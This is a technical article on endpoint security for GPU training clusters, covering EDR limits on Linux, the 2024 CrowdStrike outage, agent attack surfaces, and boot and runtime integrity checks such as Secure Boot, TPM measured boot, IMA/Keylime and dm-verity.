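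Red Canary's explanation for customers' caution is more convincing. Making programs wait for a verdict can slow a server for everyone who uses it, and on a training node it can slow the whole job. Many operators would probably record without blocking even if Linux agents matched Windows ones, so some of the Windows advantage has little value for training.

Tamper protection is a more serious gap. Red Canary describes it as mainly a Windows feature. On Linux, an agent's own process can't catch or ignore SIGKILL, the signal that ends a process at once, but an eBPF program attached to the kernel's LSM hook for signals can refuse the request before the agent dies. This contradicts Red Canary's argument that nothing on Linux can intercept SIGKILL. Meta's BpfJailer shows that a company can prevent even root from removing its security programs unless the machine is rebooted.

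Windows gives approved vendors this kind of protection as a standard feature, while a Linux operator usually has to assemble it. On both systems, the protection is unreliable once an intruder can run code in the kernel. On Windows, intruders have often done this by loading a legitimate driver with a known flaw.

### Why Linux fell behind, and how far it has caught up

Vendors built their businesses on office computers, most of which run Windows. They also mostly charge per endpoint, as Tsialemis notes, so an eight-GPU server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars may bring in about as much revenue as a laptop, even though supporting the server's unusual kernel can take far more work.

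Mass-produced malware has also mostly targeted Windows users. Red Canary partly blames vendors, arguing that Linux products have few threats to block because vendors invest too little in finding them. Both explanations could be right, since weak monitoring detects fewer attacks, which weakens the case for improving it. Outflank found plenty of public research on Windows event sources but little on their Linux equivalents.

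Linux servers usually have specialist administrators, who can reduce risk by limiting root access, removing unneeded software and patching known flaws, though stolen accounts and insiders remain a threat. Many of these administrators distrust third-party code in the kernel. According to Red Canary, many businesses expect a Linux agent to detect little and carry a high risk of problems, so they don't install one. That reduces demand for better products.

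Linux has caught up considerably since 2020. That year's kernel releases let eBPF programs use LSM hooks and added the ring buffer that many sensors now depend on. Security tools for containers then gave vendors open-source code and a growing group of customers. Some improvements are recent. *[Update] EDR Telemetry for Linux* (Aegrah, 2026), a request to update the telemetry project's Linux table, documents that version 9.1.4 of Elastic's agent added records of kernel modules being loaded and of one process inspecting or changing another. Version 9.3.0 added an option to record DNS lookups.

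Demand is also growing. Microsoft released a public preview of Defender for Linux desktops in October 2026 (Sneddon, 2026, *Microsoft Defender for Linux desktops enters public preview*). Desktop support may bring more Linux research and customers, but it doesn't directly solve the problems of a specialized GPU kernel.

### When unknown code is normal

Much of what vendors have learned on Linux web and cloud servers applies to training nodes. A login from an unexpected place, an unexplained switch to root or a new kernel module deserves attention on both. Attackers also use stolen SSH keys and misuse ordinary administration tools in much the same way.

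Detection rules that assume a fixed set of programs work poorly on research clusters. A web server may run the same few services for months, so a compiler or an unknown program is suspicious. Cluster users compile code, download packages and run programs that no security company has seen. A file hash helps little when the file was created a minute ago, and new code normally has a low reputation score.

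Training software can look suspicious even when users don't compile anything themselves. PyTorch can generate code during a job, start a compiler and load the result from a temporary directory. An attacker might do the same to avoid bringing in a recognizable malicious file. Falco has a rule that flags containers running a program absent from their original image, and a user who installs a package after the container starts can trigger it.

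An engineer debugging a frozen training job can also produce some of the same events as an intruder. In one of Aegrah's examples, the debugger gdb attaches to another process and reads its state. In another, a test program injects data into another process's memory. Elastic's agent can distinguish reading from writing, but a debugger also writes to memory when it sets a breakpoint.

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) measured false alarms on Linux machines running AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Changing files was part of normal work on these machines. The study tested detectors on 55 attacks against the agents' own stored state and on 60 legitimate runs.

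| Detector | What it examines | Attacks flagged | Legitimate runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Changes to files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Events that match rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unusual sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| CART | A decision tree based on file writes | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

STIDE caught every attack, but it also flagged almost every legitimate run, so its alerts were nearly useless. CART raised few false alarms but could evaluate only 23 of the 55 attacks. AIDE and Falco raised false alarms only when a legitimate run changed the AI agent's stored state. They could detect the change but couldn't determine whether it was malicious.

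The rates would be different for training jobs, but they illustrate how far false alarms can outnumber true alerts. Suppose a cluster runs 1,000 jobs a day and one job in 10,000 is malicious. With Falco's rates from this test, analysts would get about 350 false alarms a day and one true alert every 13 days, or roughly 4,500 false alarms for each true alert. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1% and detection stayed the same, there would still be about 130 false alarms for each true alert.

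Turning off an alert but keeping the record is much safer than excluding the directories or programs that cause the most alerts, because investigators can return to the record later. Microsoft warns that Defender's global exclusions on Linux stop antivirus detections, EDR alerts and visibility for the excluded item. Excluding users' working directories or the Python interpreter could therefore hide most of what an intruder does with a stolen research account.

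Comparing each user or project with its own past behavior may also help. In the AI agent study, a detector with a separate baseline for each profile flagged 7 of 60 legitimate runs, while one with a shared baseline flagged 10. The first also caught 20 of the 23 attacks it could judge, compared with 19 for the second. The improvement is small, and new research projects have no history to compare with.

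Separating experiments from production training would probably improve detection more. Operators can let researchers compile and debug on one group of nodes and allow only reviewed container images on the nodes that run long training jobs. An unknown program on a production node would then be much stronger evidence of an intrusion. PyTorch's generated code would still need an exception, unless engineers compiled it beforehand and included it in the image.

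## Can the security agent itself crash or expose the cluster?

It can do both, because an endpoint agent runs as root and often partly in the kernel. A bug in the agent can stop the machine, and a security flaw can give an attacker control of it. The best-documented failure came on July 19, 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon agent crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

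### Twenty-one fields, twenty values

CrowdStrike can send Falcon new detection rules in channel files without changing Falcon's code. A component called the Content Interpreter compares the rules with activity on the machine. On Windows, this component was part of Falcon's kernel driver. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one channel file crashed it.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a template for rules about interprocess communication, the exchange of data between programs on one machine. The template defined 21 input fields, but the agent's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch went unnoticed for five months because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the agent's interpreter never needed the missing value. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard in that field.

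On July 19, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific match in the 21st field. The company's validation tool approved both because it relied on the definition, which specified 21 values. The next time Windows notified the agent of interprocess communication, the interpreter tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and accessed invalid memory past the end of the list. Windows closes an ordinary program that does this, but this fault was in the kernel, so Windows itself crashed.

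The driver starts early in the boot process to catch malware that also starts early, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage*, staff had to repair every affected machine by hand and were still doing so four days later. By July 29, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again.

A simple check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one on July 25. The outage was so large because the company also hadn't released the rules in stages. The new rule failed almost as soon as a machine used it, so a trial on a few machines would very probably have exposed the problem.

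Freezing the agent's version wouldn't have protected a customer, because the channel file changed the agent's behavior without changing its code. Microsoft's certification tests didn't cover such changes either, because they tested each new Falcon release only with the channel files of that time.

### Crashes on Linux

CrowdStrike's July 2024 Falcon update didn't affect Linux. Some people credited the Linux agent's design, which can use eBPF instead of a kernel module. In *Crowdstrike did happen to Linux*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, k3ninho (2024) pointed out that Falcon had already been linked to crashes on Debian and Rocky Linux that spring.

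Neowin's *CrowdStrike broke Debian and Rocky Linux months ago but no one noticed* describes a civic technology lab whose Debian servers all crashed at once in April 2024 and wouldn't boot. Neowin blames a CrowdStrike update. A Debian bug report from the same month, *Bug#1069642* (Blank, 2024), instead concerns a particular Debian kernel release. One user wrote that all of the company's machines ran Falcon, which would explain why a computer at home didn't crash. A Debian maintainer closed the report and told users not to come back with machines in that state. This is fairly good evidence that Falcon was involved, but it doesn't establish whether the fault lay in the agent, the kernel or the combination.

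The cause is much clearer for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4. Red Hat's support article on the 9.4 kernel panic includes a trace of the kernel functions running at the time of the crash. The kernel crashed while its verifier was checking an eBPF program that Falcon was trying to load, before the program had started running. The verifier was working backward through the program's instructions when it tried to write to an invalid address.

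A verifier should reject a program it can't handle, so the bug Falcon triggered was apparently in the kernel. Neither company could easily have found the problem by testing only its own software.

Rocky Linux is built to match Red Hat's system, and its users had similar trouble after upgrading to 9.4. In the forum thread *Crowdstrike - freezing RockyLinux After 9.4 upgrade*, one of them found no log of the crash and had to uninstall Falcon to confirm the cause. Another relayed a workaround of switching the agent from eBPF to its kernel module.

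The kernel module can also crash a machine. Another Red Hat support article attributes a crash on version 8 to Falcon's module. The processor was running the system's ordinary logging service at the time, probably because a hook runs as part of whichever program triggers it. None of these reports gives a crash rate, so they don't show whether eBPF is safer in practice. It probably is, because the verifier rules out most memory errors in the agent's own kernel code, and a kernel module gets no equivalent check.

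### The same image on every node

If an agent update crashes one training node, it will probably crash the rest, because the nodes usually run the same image on the same hardware around the clock. A company's laptops are less likely to all crash together, since they differ in age, software and settings, and some are switched off when an update arrives.

Rare crashes matter more on a cluster than on a single server. If an agent crashes each node once every ten years on average, the owner of a single server might never see a crash. A job on 1,000 nodes would lose a node about every 3.7 days, and a job on 10,000 nodes about every nine hours. Each crash can stop the whole job and send it back to its last checkpoint.

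Stateless nodes are easier to recover after an agent crashes them because nobody needs to repair them individually. The operator can remove the agent from the central image, or revert to an older one, and restart every node. This works only if the servers that supply the image are still running, so they shouldn't receive an agent update at the same time as the compute nodes. An agent that downloads the newest rules at every start could crash a restored node again unless the operator blocks the download.

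Restarting a stateless node also erases local evidence, so operators need to send kernel messages and crash dumps to another server if they want to know what caused a crash.

### Staged updates

CrowdStrike now tests new rules on a small group, then releases them to successively larger groups, called deployment rings. It waits after each stage to collect data and can withdraw a rule that causes crashes, slowdowns or a surge of false alarms. Customers can also choose where and when the rules arrive. Microsoft made gradual releases a condition of its program for security vendors, according to the company's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). That condition covers Windows updates, so a cluster operator should ask whether a vendor also releases its Linux updates gradually.

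Operators can add their own stages by pinning both the agent's software version and its content version until they have tested newer ones. The test nodes should run the production image and a real training job. The test should last well beyond startup, because in Red Hat's example the machine had been up for almost eight minutes when the verifier crashed.

A small test will catch a fault like the one in July 2024 but can easily miss a rare one. If an update gives each node a 0.1% chance of crashing per day, a three-day test on eight nodes has only about a 2% chance of seeing a crash. On 10,000 nodes, it would cause about ten crashes a day. Larger rings and longer waits improve the odds of catching a rare fault but leave more of the cluster without the new protection.

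With three rollout rings and a day's wait after each, most nodes would get a new rule three days late. That delay would have removed most of the value of the malware rule that Meta sent to all its servers within 15 minutes. Staying on an old version for months causes other problems. For example, Red Hat found that older Falcon releases could no longer isolate a machine after a kernel update.

Updating different machines at different speeds is a reasonable compromise. Login nodes are more exposed to attackers, and a crash there seldom stops a running job, so they can receive new rules within minutes. Compute nodes can wait for a longer test or a planned pause in training. Operators can also send out rules faster when only a user-space daemon reads them than when kernel code does, because a daemon can usually crash and restart without taking the node down.

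### The agent as a target

An agent must read data that attackers control, including file contents, command lines and network traffic. It reads much of this data as root, so a bug in handling one malicious file can give the attacker root privileges. The July 2024 bug was of this general kind, though CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that an outside review found no way for an attacker to exploit it.

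Researchers have found exploitable flaws in other parts of these products. *Researcher Releases FalconFlank PoC Showing Privilege Escalation in CrowdStrike Falcon* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a proof-of-concept attack that uses Falcon's removal of malicious macros to gain higher privileges on an up-to-date Windows machine. *CVE-2026-57909* (Do Son, 2026) describes two critical flaws in WatchGuard's Windows agent that let an attacker run code remotely without logging in.

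Both cases involve Windows, and a training node has little need for macro removal. But Linux agents also run with high privileges, process complicated input and connect to a network. An operator can reduce the risk by turning off features that a compute node doesn't need and by letting the agent communicate only with its own servers.

The console that controls the agents is an even more valuable target. The Hacker News' *Critical Check Point Management Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code as Root* (2026) describes a flaw in the login code of the security company Check Point's management servers that attackers could exploit without an account. A similar flaw in an endpoint console could expose every node it manages.

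An attacker who steals an administrator's console account may not need a software flaw. The attacker could use the console's remote shell to run commands as root across the cluster, or use its file collection feature to copy model weights over a connection that the firewall already allows. Isolating a few nodes would stop a large job. All of this could look like the security team's work in the agent's records.

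Microsoft is previewing Selective Response Actions, a feature that lets an organization restrict high-impact commands on its most valuable machines. Operators should check that it covers their Linux nodes before relying on it. They can also turn off the remote shell on compute nodes, require a second person to approve commands, and limit how many nodes one command can reach. These limits slow the response to a real incident, but one person should seldom start a response across thousands of nodes alone.

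### What an eBPF loader is allowed to do

Linux divides root's powers into capabilities, which an administrator can grant separately. A process needs `CAP_BPF` to load eBPF programs and `CAP_PERFMON` to attach them for tracing. *KrakenGuard* (Patel, Buhl-Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this division is too coarse. A process with both capabilities can observe every other process on the machine and read arbitrary memory. The kernel can't limit these powers to one container, even if the process runs inside one.

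The verifier checks whether a program is safe for the kernel to run, but it can't detect whether the program's purpose is malicious, so it doesn't solve this problem. Patel and colleagues describe an attack on kubelet, the program that manages containers on a Kubernetes node. A malicious eBPF program waits for kubelet to read data from the kernel, then replaces the data with instructions for a container that has administrator powers. The attacker can use that container to take over the node.

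A process with enough privileges can also open and change any of the maps on the machine in which eBPF programs keep their data. Tetragon, for instance, uses a map to store references to the eBPF programs it runs next, and an attacker could replace them. An intruder who takes over a performance monitor might therefore be able to blind the security sensor on the same machine.

KrakenGuard is a research prototype in which applications don't load eBPF programs themselves. Instead, they send them to a trusted daemon, which loads only those that comply with the administrator's policy. The policy can specify which kernel functions a program may call, which maps and memory it may use, and which values it may return. For example, a policy could let a network monitor read packets but not change them.

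The daemon checks programs by symbolic execution. It treats a program's input as unknown and follows both sides of every branch that depends on that input, so the check covers all possible inputs. The daemon also checks for pairs of programs that use the same map entries or memory.

In the tests, KrakenGuard blocked two malicious programs, including the one that attacks kubelet, and three others that exploited known bugs in the verifier or related kernel functions. Most checks took less than a second, and the slowest successful one took 28 seconds. Comparing the two most complicated programs took about a minute. These delays occur only when a program loads, so they don't slow hooks during training.

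Whether KrakenGuard would work for an endpoint agent is much less clear. The seven harmless programs in the tests all handled network traffic. Security sensors often have to follow pointers through the kernel's records of processes and files, but KrakenGuard assumes that a program uses only its maps and its input. Another program took so long to analyze that KrakenGuard would have rejected it. The daemon's models of kernel functions are also specific to a kernel version, so operators would have another component to update on nodes whose kernels are already hard to support.

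KrakenGuard also wouldn't have prevented the Red Hat crash, because it passes approved programs to the ordinary kernel verifier, where that crash happened. For now, operators can get much of KrakenGuard's benefit by giving eBPF capabilities to the agent's daemon but not to any user's container.

### The risk of having no agent

An operator could avoid all of these problems by leaving the agent off the compute nodes, but the cluster could then miss an intrusion like the six-month one that Leal and colleagues reviewed, unless its login nodes, network or scheduler records revealed it. The uniformity that spreads a faulty update also helps an attacker, since an exploit that works on one node should work on the others.

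A crashed cluster is obvious, and the operator can usually restore it within days, but stolen model weights can't be recovered, and the owner may never learn of the theft. This is a good argument for some monitoring, especially on clusters that hold valuable weights. It doesn't justify every feature of a commercial agent, and operators can move part of the monitoring off the host.

### Moving security code out of the kernel

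Since 2024, Microsoft has worked with vendors on a way to run Windows security products in user space, where a bug should crash only the product. Some vendors were wary, and ESET, a security company, insisted in Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) that kernel access remain available. Experts interviewed by CIO Dive warned that a user-space product would be slower and easier for malware to disable. One also said that such a product would detect a new process only after it had started, which could be too late to stop it.

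Microsoft released the Windows endpoint security platform for Windows 11 on November 17, 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, Windows itself now collects events on files, processes and other activity and passes them to the security product. The product can block an action without running its own code in the kernel. Windows can also recover if a product or one of its rules causes problems during startup, as happened in the worst part of the July 2024 outage.

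Sophos planned to adopt the platform by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike expects to bring it to Falcon in the first quarter of 2027. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu describes it as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon already has, so the company evidently plans to keep its kernel driver for now. ESET's Tony Anscombe told CIO Dive that a mixture of kernel and user-space code was the most likely outcome.

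None of this directly changes a Linux training node. The nearest equivalent on Linux is the move from kernel modules to eBPF, which leaves less of the vendor's code in the kernel but still depends on the kernel's verifier. Before buying an agent, an operator can ask the vendor which parts run in the kernel and which of those read downloaded rules. The operator should also kill the agent's daemon on a test node during a training job to see whether the job keeps running and whether the console reports that the agent has stopped.

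## How can operators tell that a node still runs the system it was given?

Operators can check a node for drift, which is any difference between its current state and its intended image or configuration, instead of judging each event on it. This approach suits training clusters because thousands of nodes may start from one image, which serves as a reference for all of them. An intruder can cause drift, but so can a failed update or a fix that an administrator made and forgot.

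### From power-on to the first job

Warewulf is open-source software that boots cluster nodes over the network. Warewulf's *Cluster Provisioning* describes how a stateless node starts:

1. The node's firmware initializes the hardware, including the network card.
2. A small network-boot program in the firmware (PXE) requests an address. The reply also tells the node where to download a bootloader, the program that starts the operating system.
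3. The bootloader downloads the kernel, the image and the overlays, which are configuration files that Warewulf places on top of the image.
4. The kernel starts, with the image as its root file system.
5. An optional program called wwclient stays on the node and keeps refreshing some of the overlays. The setup guide *install wartewulf4* (2024) puts the default interval at one minute.

The operator's health check then tests the node, and the scheduler can send it a job. Some firmware can't load a large image directly, so Warewulf can also start a small temporary system that fetches the full image and unpacks it into tmpfs, a file system held in memory. By default, tmpfs can use up to half of the node's memory.

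Slow boot times used to discourage operators from rebooting nodes often. Los Alamos National Laboratory cut boot times from eight minutes to 40 seconds with OpenCHAMI, a newer provisioning system, according to the University of Bristol's *OpenCHAMI joins HPSF*. At that speed, rebooting 1,000 nodes once takes about 11 node-hours instead of 133.

Secure Boot, a firmware feature, stops a node from starting an unsigned kernel. Warewulf's *Bootloaders* describes a chain of checks in which the firmware checks Microsoft's signature on a small program called shim, shim checks the Linux distributor's signature on the bootloader GRUB, and GRUB checks the kernel. If any check fails, the boot stops. Warewulf supports this chain only with GRUB, and its GRUB support is still a technology preview.

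Secure Boot's chain of checks has a large gap on a stateless node. Funtoo's *UEFI Secure Boot and SHIM* notes that shim checks the bootloader and kernel but not GRUB's configuration or the initial file system. In Warewulf's simpler boot method, that initial file system is the entire operating system image. A node could therefore pass every Secure Boot check while running a genuine kernel with a tampered operating system image.

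In *Securing Network-Booting Linux Systems at the Example of bwLehrpool and bwForCluster NEMO*, Moser (2023) describes a test at the University of Freiburg of one way to close the gap. The method combines the kernel, its settings and a small initial file system into one signed file. Secure Boot alone caused no significant delay, while the combined file added about five seconds to a boot. Moser averaged only three runs of each setup and used computer-lab images instead of a cluster. Still, five seconds is a short delay for a node that boots once a day. However, settings that differ between nodes, such as network addresses, have to be supplied separately, and every change to the file needs a new signature.

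The download is another weak point. Warewulf's *Security* describes how a user on a node can usually imitate a boot request and download the image and overlays, including any private keys in them. Warewulf recommends booting over a separate network, which the node leaves once its operating system is running. Warewulf can also require an asset tag, a text string in the firmware that only root or someone with physical access can read. Warewulf (2026) released version 4.7.0 on May 12. Its *v4.7.0 Release Notes* list encrypted connections to the server as a new feature, and the release also stopped wwclient from writing the asset key to its logs.

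### What survives a reboot

| Part of the system | After an ordinary reboot |
|---|---|
| Operating system in memory and running programs | Gone; the node loads a fresh copy |
| Files on a local disk | Remain, unless the operator has set the node to wipe them |
| Firmware of the motherboard and management controller | Remains |
| Firmware of the GPUs and network cards | Remains |
| Central image | Remains, so any malware in it returns |
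| Stolen passwords and keys | Still work |

Each reboot gives a node the same software from the server that its neighbors get, which is why Warewulf's documentation says that nodes can't fall out of sync. But a node may run for weeks between reboots, and a reboot leaves the firmware unchanged and may leave the disk unchanged too. Penguin Solutions' *ClusterWareAI Overview*, for example, describes wiping the local disk at boot as an option operators can turn on.

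Malicious firmware is probably the worst of these surviving threats, because it can interfere with the next boot before any security software starts. *Modernizing the HPC System Software Stack* (2020) recommends allowing firmware changes only through the baseboard management controller, so that someone with root access on the node can't make them. This protects the firmware from an attacker using a stolen research account, but it makes the controller and its network more attractive targets. Operators can also compare firmware with known versions between jobs, as Guo and colleagues advise. Eclypsium, a company that sells such checks, compares devices with a database of more than 30 million known-good files, but its product page gives no detection rates.

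A tampered central image can spread to the whole cluster through ordinary reboots. Later checks may miss the tampering because they usually take their reference values from that image. Operators therefore need to protect the machine that builds images at least as carefully as the nodes. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *OpenCHAMI for AI Systems* (2026) describes a fixed release schedule for its GPU clusters, in which automated tests determine which configuration is released. The schedule also gives the laboratory a record of what each node should be running.

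Los Alamos can also reboot in seconds with kexec, a Linux feature that lets the running kernel load its replacement directly. Not running the firmware again saves most of the time, but it makes the reboot less useful for security. The old system downloads and loads the new kernel, so an intruder with root there could substitute a different one. A full restart is much safer after a suspected break-in.

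### Measured boot in three steps

Secure Boot allows or refuses software, while measured boot records what started so that another machine can check it later. The record depends on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor, either on its own chip or built into the main processor. The TPM has platform configuration registers (PCRs), which no software can set directly. Software can only extend a register:

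PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

The measurement is a hash of a file or setting. The symbol || joins it to the register's old value, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256.

To see how the values build up in a toy version, suppose every value has two digits and the register starts at 00. H divides the joined four-digit number by 97 and keeps the remainder.

| Step | Measurement | Calculation | New register value |
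|---|---|---|---|
| The firmware measures the bootloader | 31 | 0031 ÷ 97 | 31 |
| The bootloader measures the kernel | 58 | 3158 ÷ 97 | 54 |
| The bootloader measures the initial file system | 46 | 5446 ÷ 97 | 14 |

If an intruder changes the kernel so that its measurement becomes 59, the register ends at 17 instead of 14. The order of measurements also matters, according to slides hosted by SoS-VO (2025), an online community for security researchers. Measuring the file system before the kernel would give 87.

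The altered kernel can't erase this evidence, because the bootloader measured the kernel before running it. With the toy function, the kernel could still hide the change by adding a fourth measurement of 60, which brings the register back to 14. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

To check the node, a verifier on another machine sends it a fresh random number. The TPM signs its register values together with that number to produce a quote, so an intruder can't reuse an old one. The node also sends its boot log, and the verifier recomputes the register values from the log to confirm that they match the signed ones. The verifier then compares each log entry with a list of approved hashes.

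The list of expected hashes catches an attack that Secure Boot can miss. *Attestation Security*, part of the manual for the open-source attestation system Keylime, warns that an attacker can install an old bootloader that has a known flaw and a valid signature. A verifier that has the current bootloader's hash will reject the old one, even though Secure Boot may accept it.

Measured boot still depends on whatever takes the first measurement. The TPM can't verify the firmware's report of the bootloader, so malicious firmware could report the hash of a good bootloader and start a bad one. In Keylime's example, the management controller authenticates the firmware, so an intruder who takes over that controller could undermine every later stage of the boot.

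Moser found in 2023 that data center servers often lacked a TPM, and doubted that the extra security justified the cost at Freiburg. Freiburg already kept a decryption key in each server's asset tag, and root can use a key whether it is stored there or in a TPM. However, a TPM never reveals the key, so an intruder can't use it after leaving the machine. A TPM also keeps its identity through reboots, which could help a stateless node show that it is still the same machine. The operator has to record which TPM belongs to which node, because the manufacturer's certificate doesn't identify the server.

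### Recording files as they run

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), part of the Linux kernel, continues the record after boot. When a program starts or loads a library, IMA hashes the file, adds the hash to a log and extends a TPM register before the code runs. The operator writes a policy that determines which files IMA measures.

Keylime's agent sends the log and a quote to a verifier, which checks each hash against an allow-list. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* suggests testing this by running an unlisted script as root. In its example, the verifier finds 781 good entries and one file that isn't on the list, marks the node as failed and stops checking it. On a research cluster, a harmless new program could therefore stop the monitoring of its node until somebody fixes the list.

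The sample IMA policy in the same guide would be a serious mistake on many stateless nodes because it skips files on tmpfs. Warewulf's two-stage boot puts the whole operating system on tmpfs, so IMA would measure almost none of it. Skipping tmpfs is reasonable on an ordinary server, where it mostly holds temporary files. The policy also skips overlayfs, a file system that places a writable layer over a read-only one. Containers commonly use overlayfs, and so does one of the boot styles in Penguin Solutions' *Boot Configurations*. Operators need to write a policy for their own boot method and confirm that a changed system program appears in the log.

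IMA can also miss Python code. Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois, told Linux developers in February 2025 that when a user passes a script to an interpreter, IMA measures the interpreter and not the script. On a training node, the log could show an approved copy of Python but not the program it ran. Measuring every file that Python reads would include the scripts, but Wang suspected that the load would be unbearable.

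Wang was also concerned that IMA normally measures an unchanged file only once per boot. An intruder can run a program from a directory that Keylime ignores, then move it to a monitored directory on the same file system. IMA treats it as the same file and adds no new entry, so Keylime never checks it in the monitored directory. After an update, an old program with a known flaw can also run again without a new entry. Regular reboots would clear this history, but a long training job delays them.

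*PRA-TLS* (2026) summarizes experiments by Ruffin and colleagues, who identified five ways to evade IMA-based detection and found that unexpected operating system updates made Keylime's checks fail. Clusters with central images should have fewer of these false alarms, because nodes don't update themselves. Keylime has a tool that builds an allow-list from a file system, so an operator can generate one from each new image and use it for every node.

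Sources differ on how much IMA slows a system. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) tested it by compiling the Linux kernel as root, with a policy that measured every program and every file that root read, and found no noticeable slowdown. But the results are on a logarithmic graph, where a loss of a few percent would be hard to see, and a compile uses many of the same tools repeatedly. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for runtime monitoring* warns that IMA may significantly affect performance when it measures many files.

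The difference probably depends on which files the policy includes. Measuring a few thousand programs once after boot takes little time. If the policy includes every file that root reads, and a training container runs as root, IMA may have to hash a checkpoint before the job can open it. At 1 GB per second, hashing a 100 GB checkpoint would delay the job by 100 seconds. Limiting the policy to programs, libraries and kernel modules avoids most of this hashing.

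The checks are fairly quick. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a proposal for detecting cheating in Linux games, lists about 12 seconds for Keylime's first check of a machine and under 3 seconds for later ones. In the 2019 bare-metal study, detecting an unlisted script took under a second once the evidence was available. None of these tests involved a training job, but a 12-second check before a node's first job would add little to a 40-second boot.

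### Attesting the GPU

A TPM record of the server's boot contains little information about the GPU's own firmware. Nvidia's data-center GPUs can supply separate evidence, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how. Each GPU has a secret built into its hardware, which it combines with measurements of its firmware to produce a signing key. A verifier checks a chain of certificates that leads back to Nvidia, then requests a signed report. The report has 64 records containing hashes of components such as firmware and configuration, which the verifier compares with a list of allowed values.

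Nvidia runs services that supply the reference values and check certificates. Its command-line tool can also verify the report on the node itself, but that check is only as reliable as the node's operating system. An intruder with root could replace the tool with one that always reports success. Verifying the signed report on another machine avoids this.

It is less clear how well this works on bare metal. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) says Nvidia's method requires a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area that isolates a workload from the rest of the machine. Nvidia's instructions are written for confidential virtual machines, which use such an environment, but they describe one later step as necessary only when confidential computing is on. That suggests the tool can also work with confidential computing off. An operator should test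 the tool on the actual nodes before making it a condition for running jobs.

A successful GPU check shows that the hardware is genuine and its firmware has the expected hashes. It doesn't show which programs the GPU is running, or that approved firmware has no flaws. Likewise, *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's protected virtual machines, explains that a measurement identifies the software that started, but doesn't show that it is secure or that nobody has compromised it since.

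The age of the evidence matters as much as its content, because a quote signed ten seconds ago can describe a boot from a month ago.

| Check | What a pass shows | When it was last true |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Boot | The bootloader and kernel had accepted signatures | At the last full boot |
| Measured boot | The boot files had approved hashes, if the firmware reported them honestly | At the last full boot |
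| IMA with Keylime | The measured programs were on the allow-list | When IMA measured each one, possibly weeks ago |
| GPU attestation | The GPU is genuine and has approved firmware | When the GPU took the measurements |
| Comparison with the image | The scanned files matched | When the scan read each file |

### Finding files that have changed

File-integrity monitoring compares the current hashes of files with hashes recorded earlier. Some tools rescan on a schedule, while others wait for the kernel to report a write and then hash only the changed file. Waiting for events usually adds less load, but the tool can miss changes if the kernel reports them faster than it can process them. File-integrity tools also need a good list of exceptions to avoid false alarms like those AIDE raised in the AI agent study.

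Operators can periodically compare a node's system with the central image without needing any history from the node. A management server can hash the image when it builds it, and the node then hashes its own copy. If one core hashes 1 GB per second, an 8 GB image takes 8 seconds. An hourly scan would use 0.2% of that core, but a scan every minute would use 13% and compete with training for memory. Like an agent's scans, these should run together on reserved cores or between jobs. Longer gaps reduce the load but give an intruder more time to change a file and restore it before the next scan.

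A verified file system checks data as the kernel reads it. Linux's dm-verity divides a read-only image into blocks, usually 4 KB each, and stores a hash of each one. It then groups the hashes into blocks and hashes those, repeating the process until one root hash represents the whole image. A 4 KB block holds 128 SHA-256 hashes, so three levels cover the roughly two million blocks of an 8 GB image. When the kernel reads a changed block, the chain of hashes computed from it no longer matches the root hash, and the read fails.

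CLIP OS's *Boot chain and integrity guarantees* describes a Linux system that combines this method with Secure Boot. The firmware checks a signed file containing the kernel, its settings and an initial file system. The initial file system then opens the verified image. A stateless node could use the same design, with the root hash inside the signed file, to prevent a genuine kernel from starting a tampered image.

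Many programs need to write to the root file system, so operators often put a writable layer on top of the read-only image. Penguin Solutions offers a boot style that keeps a compressed read-only image in memory and combines it with a writable tmpfs through overlayfs. An intruder can place a false copy of a system program in the writable layer, where it hides the original. dm-verity would not detect the false copy, because it checks only the read-only image, which hasn't changed.

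The same layer makes the change easy to find, though, because it contains only files that someone has added, changed or deleted since boot. A tool can examine a few hundred files there instead of hashing all 8 GB. A read-only image with a small writable layer is therefore probably the best of these designs for a training node.

| Method | Load on the node | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| File-integrity monitoring | Low for occasional changes, with bursts during full scans | Excluded directories and missed events |
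| Periodic comparison with the image | Rises with image size and scan frequency | Changes reversed between scans, and files outside the image |
| Verified file system | A hash check when the kernel reads data from the image | The writable layer, and data already in memory |

Configuration can also change a node without changing its image. For example, pact, which manages nodes started by OpenCHAMI, loads a read-only image and then receives kernel settings, modules and storage mounts over the network. An operator needs to compare these with the intended ones, in addition to checking the image.

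### One odd node among a thousand

Many checks take less work when nodes are identical. A scanner looking for malware and known flaws on 1,000 separate servers may have to read 8 TB of operating system files. If all 1,000 use the same 8 GB image, the scanner can read it once on a management server while the GPUs keep working. When researchers discover a new flaw, the operator can scan the stored images to find the affected nodes without contacting any of them.

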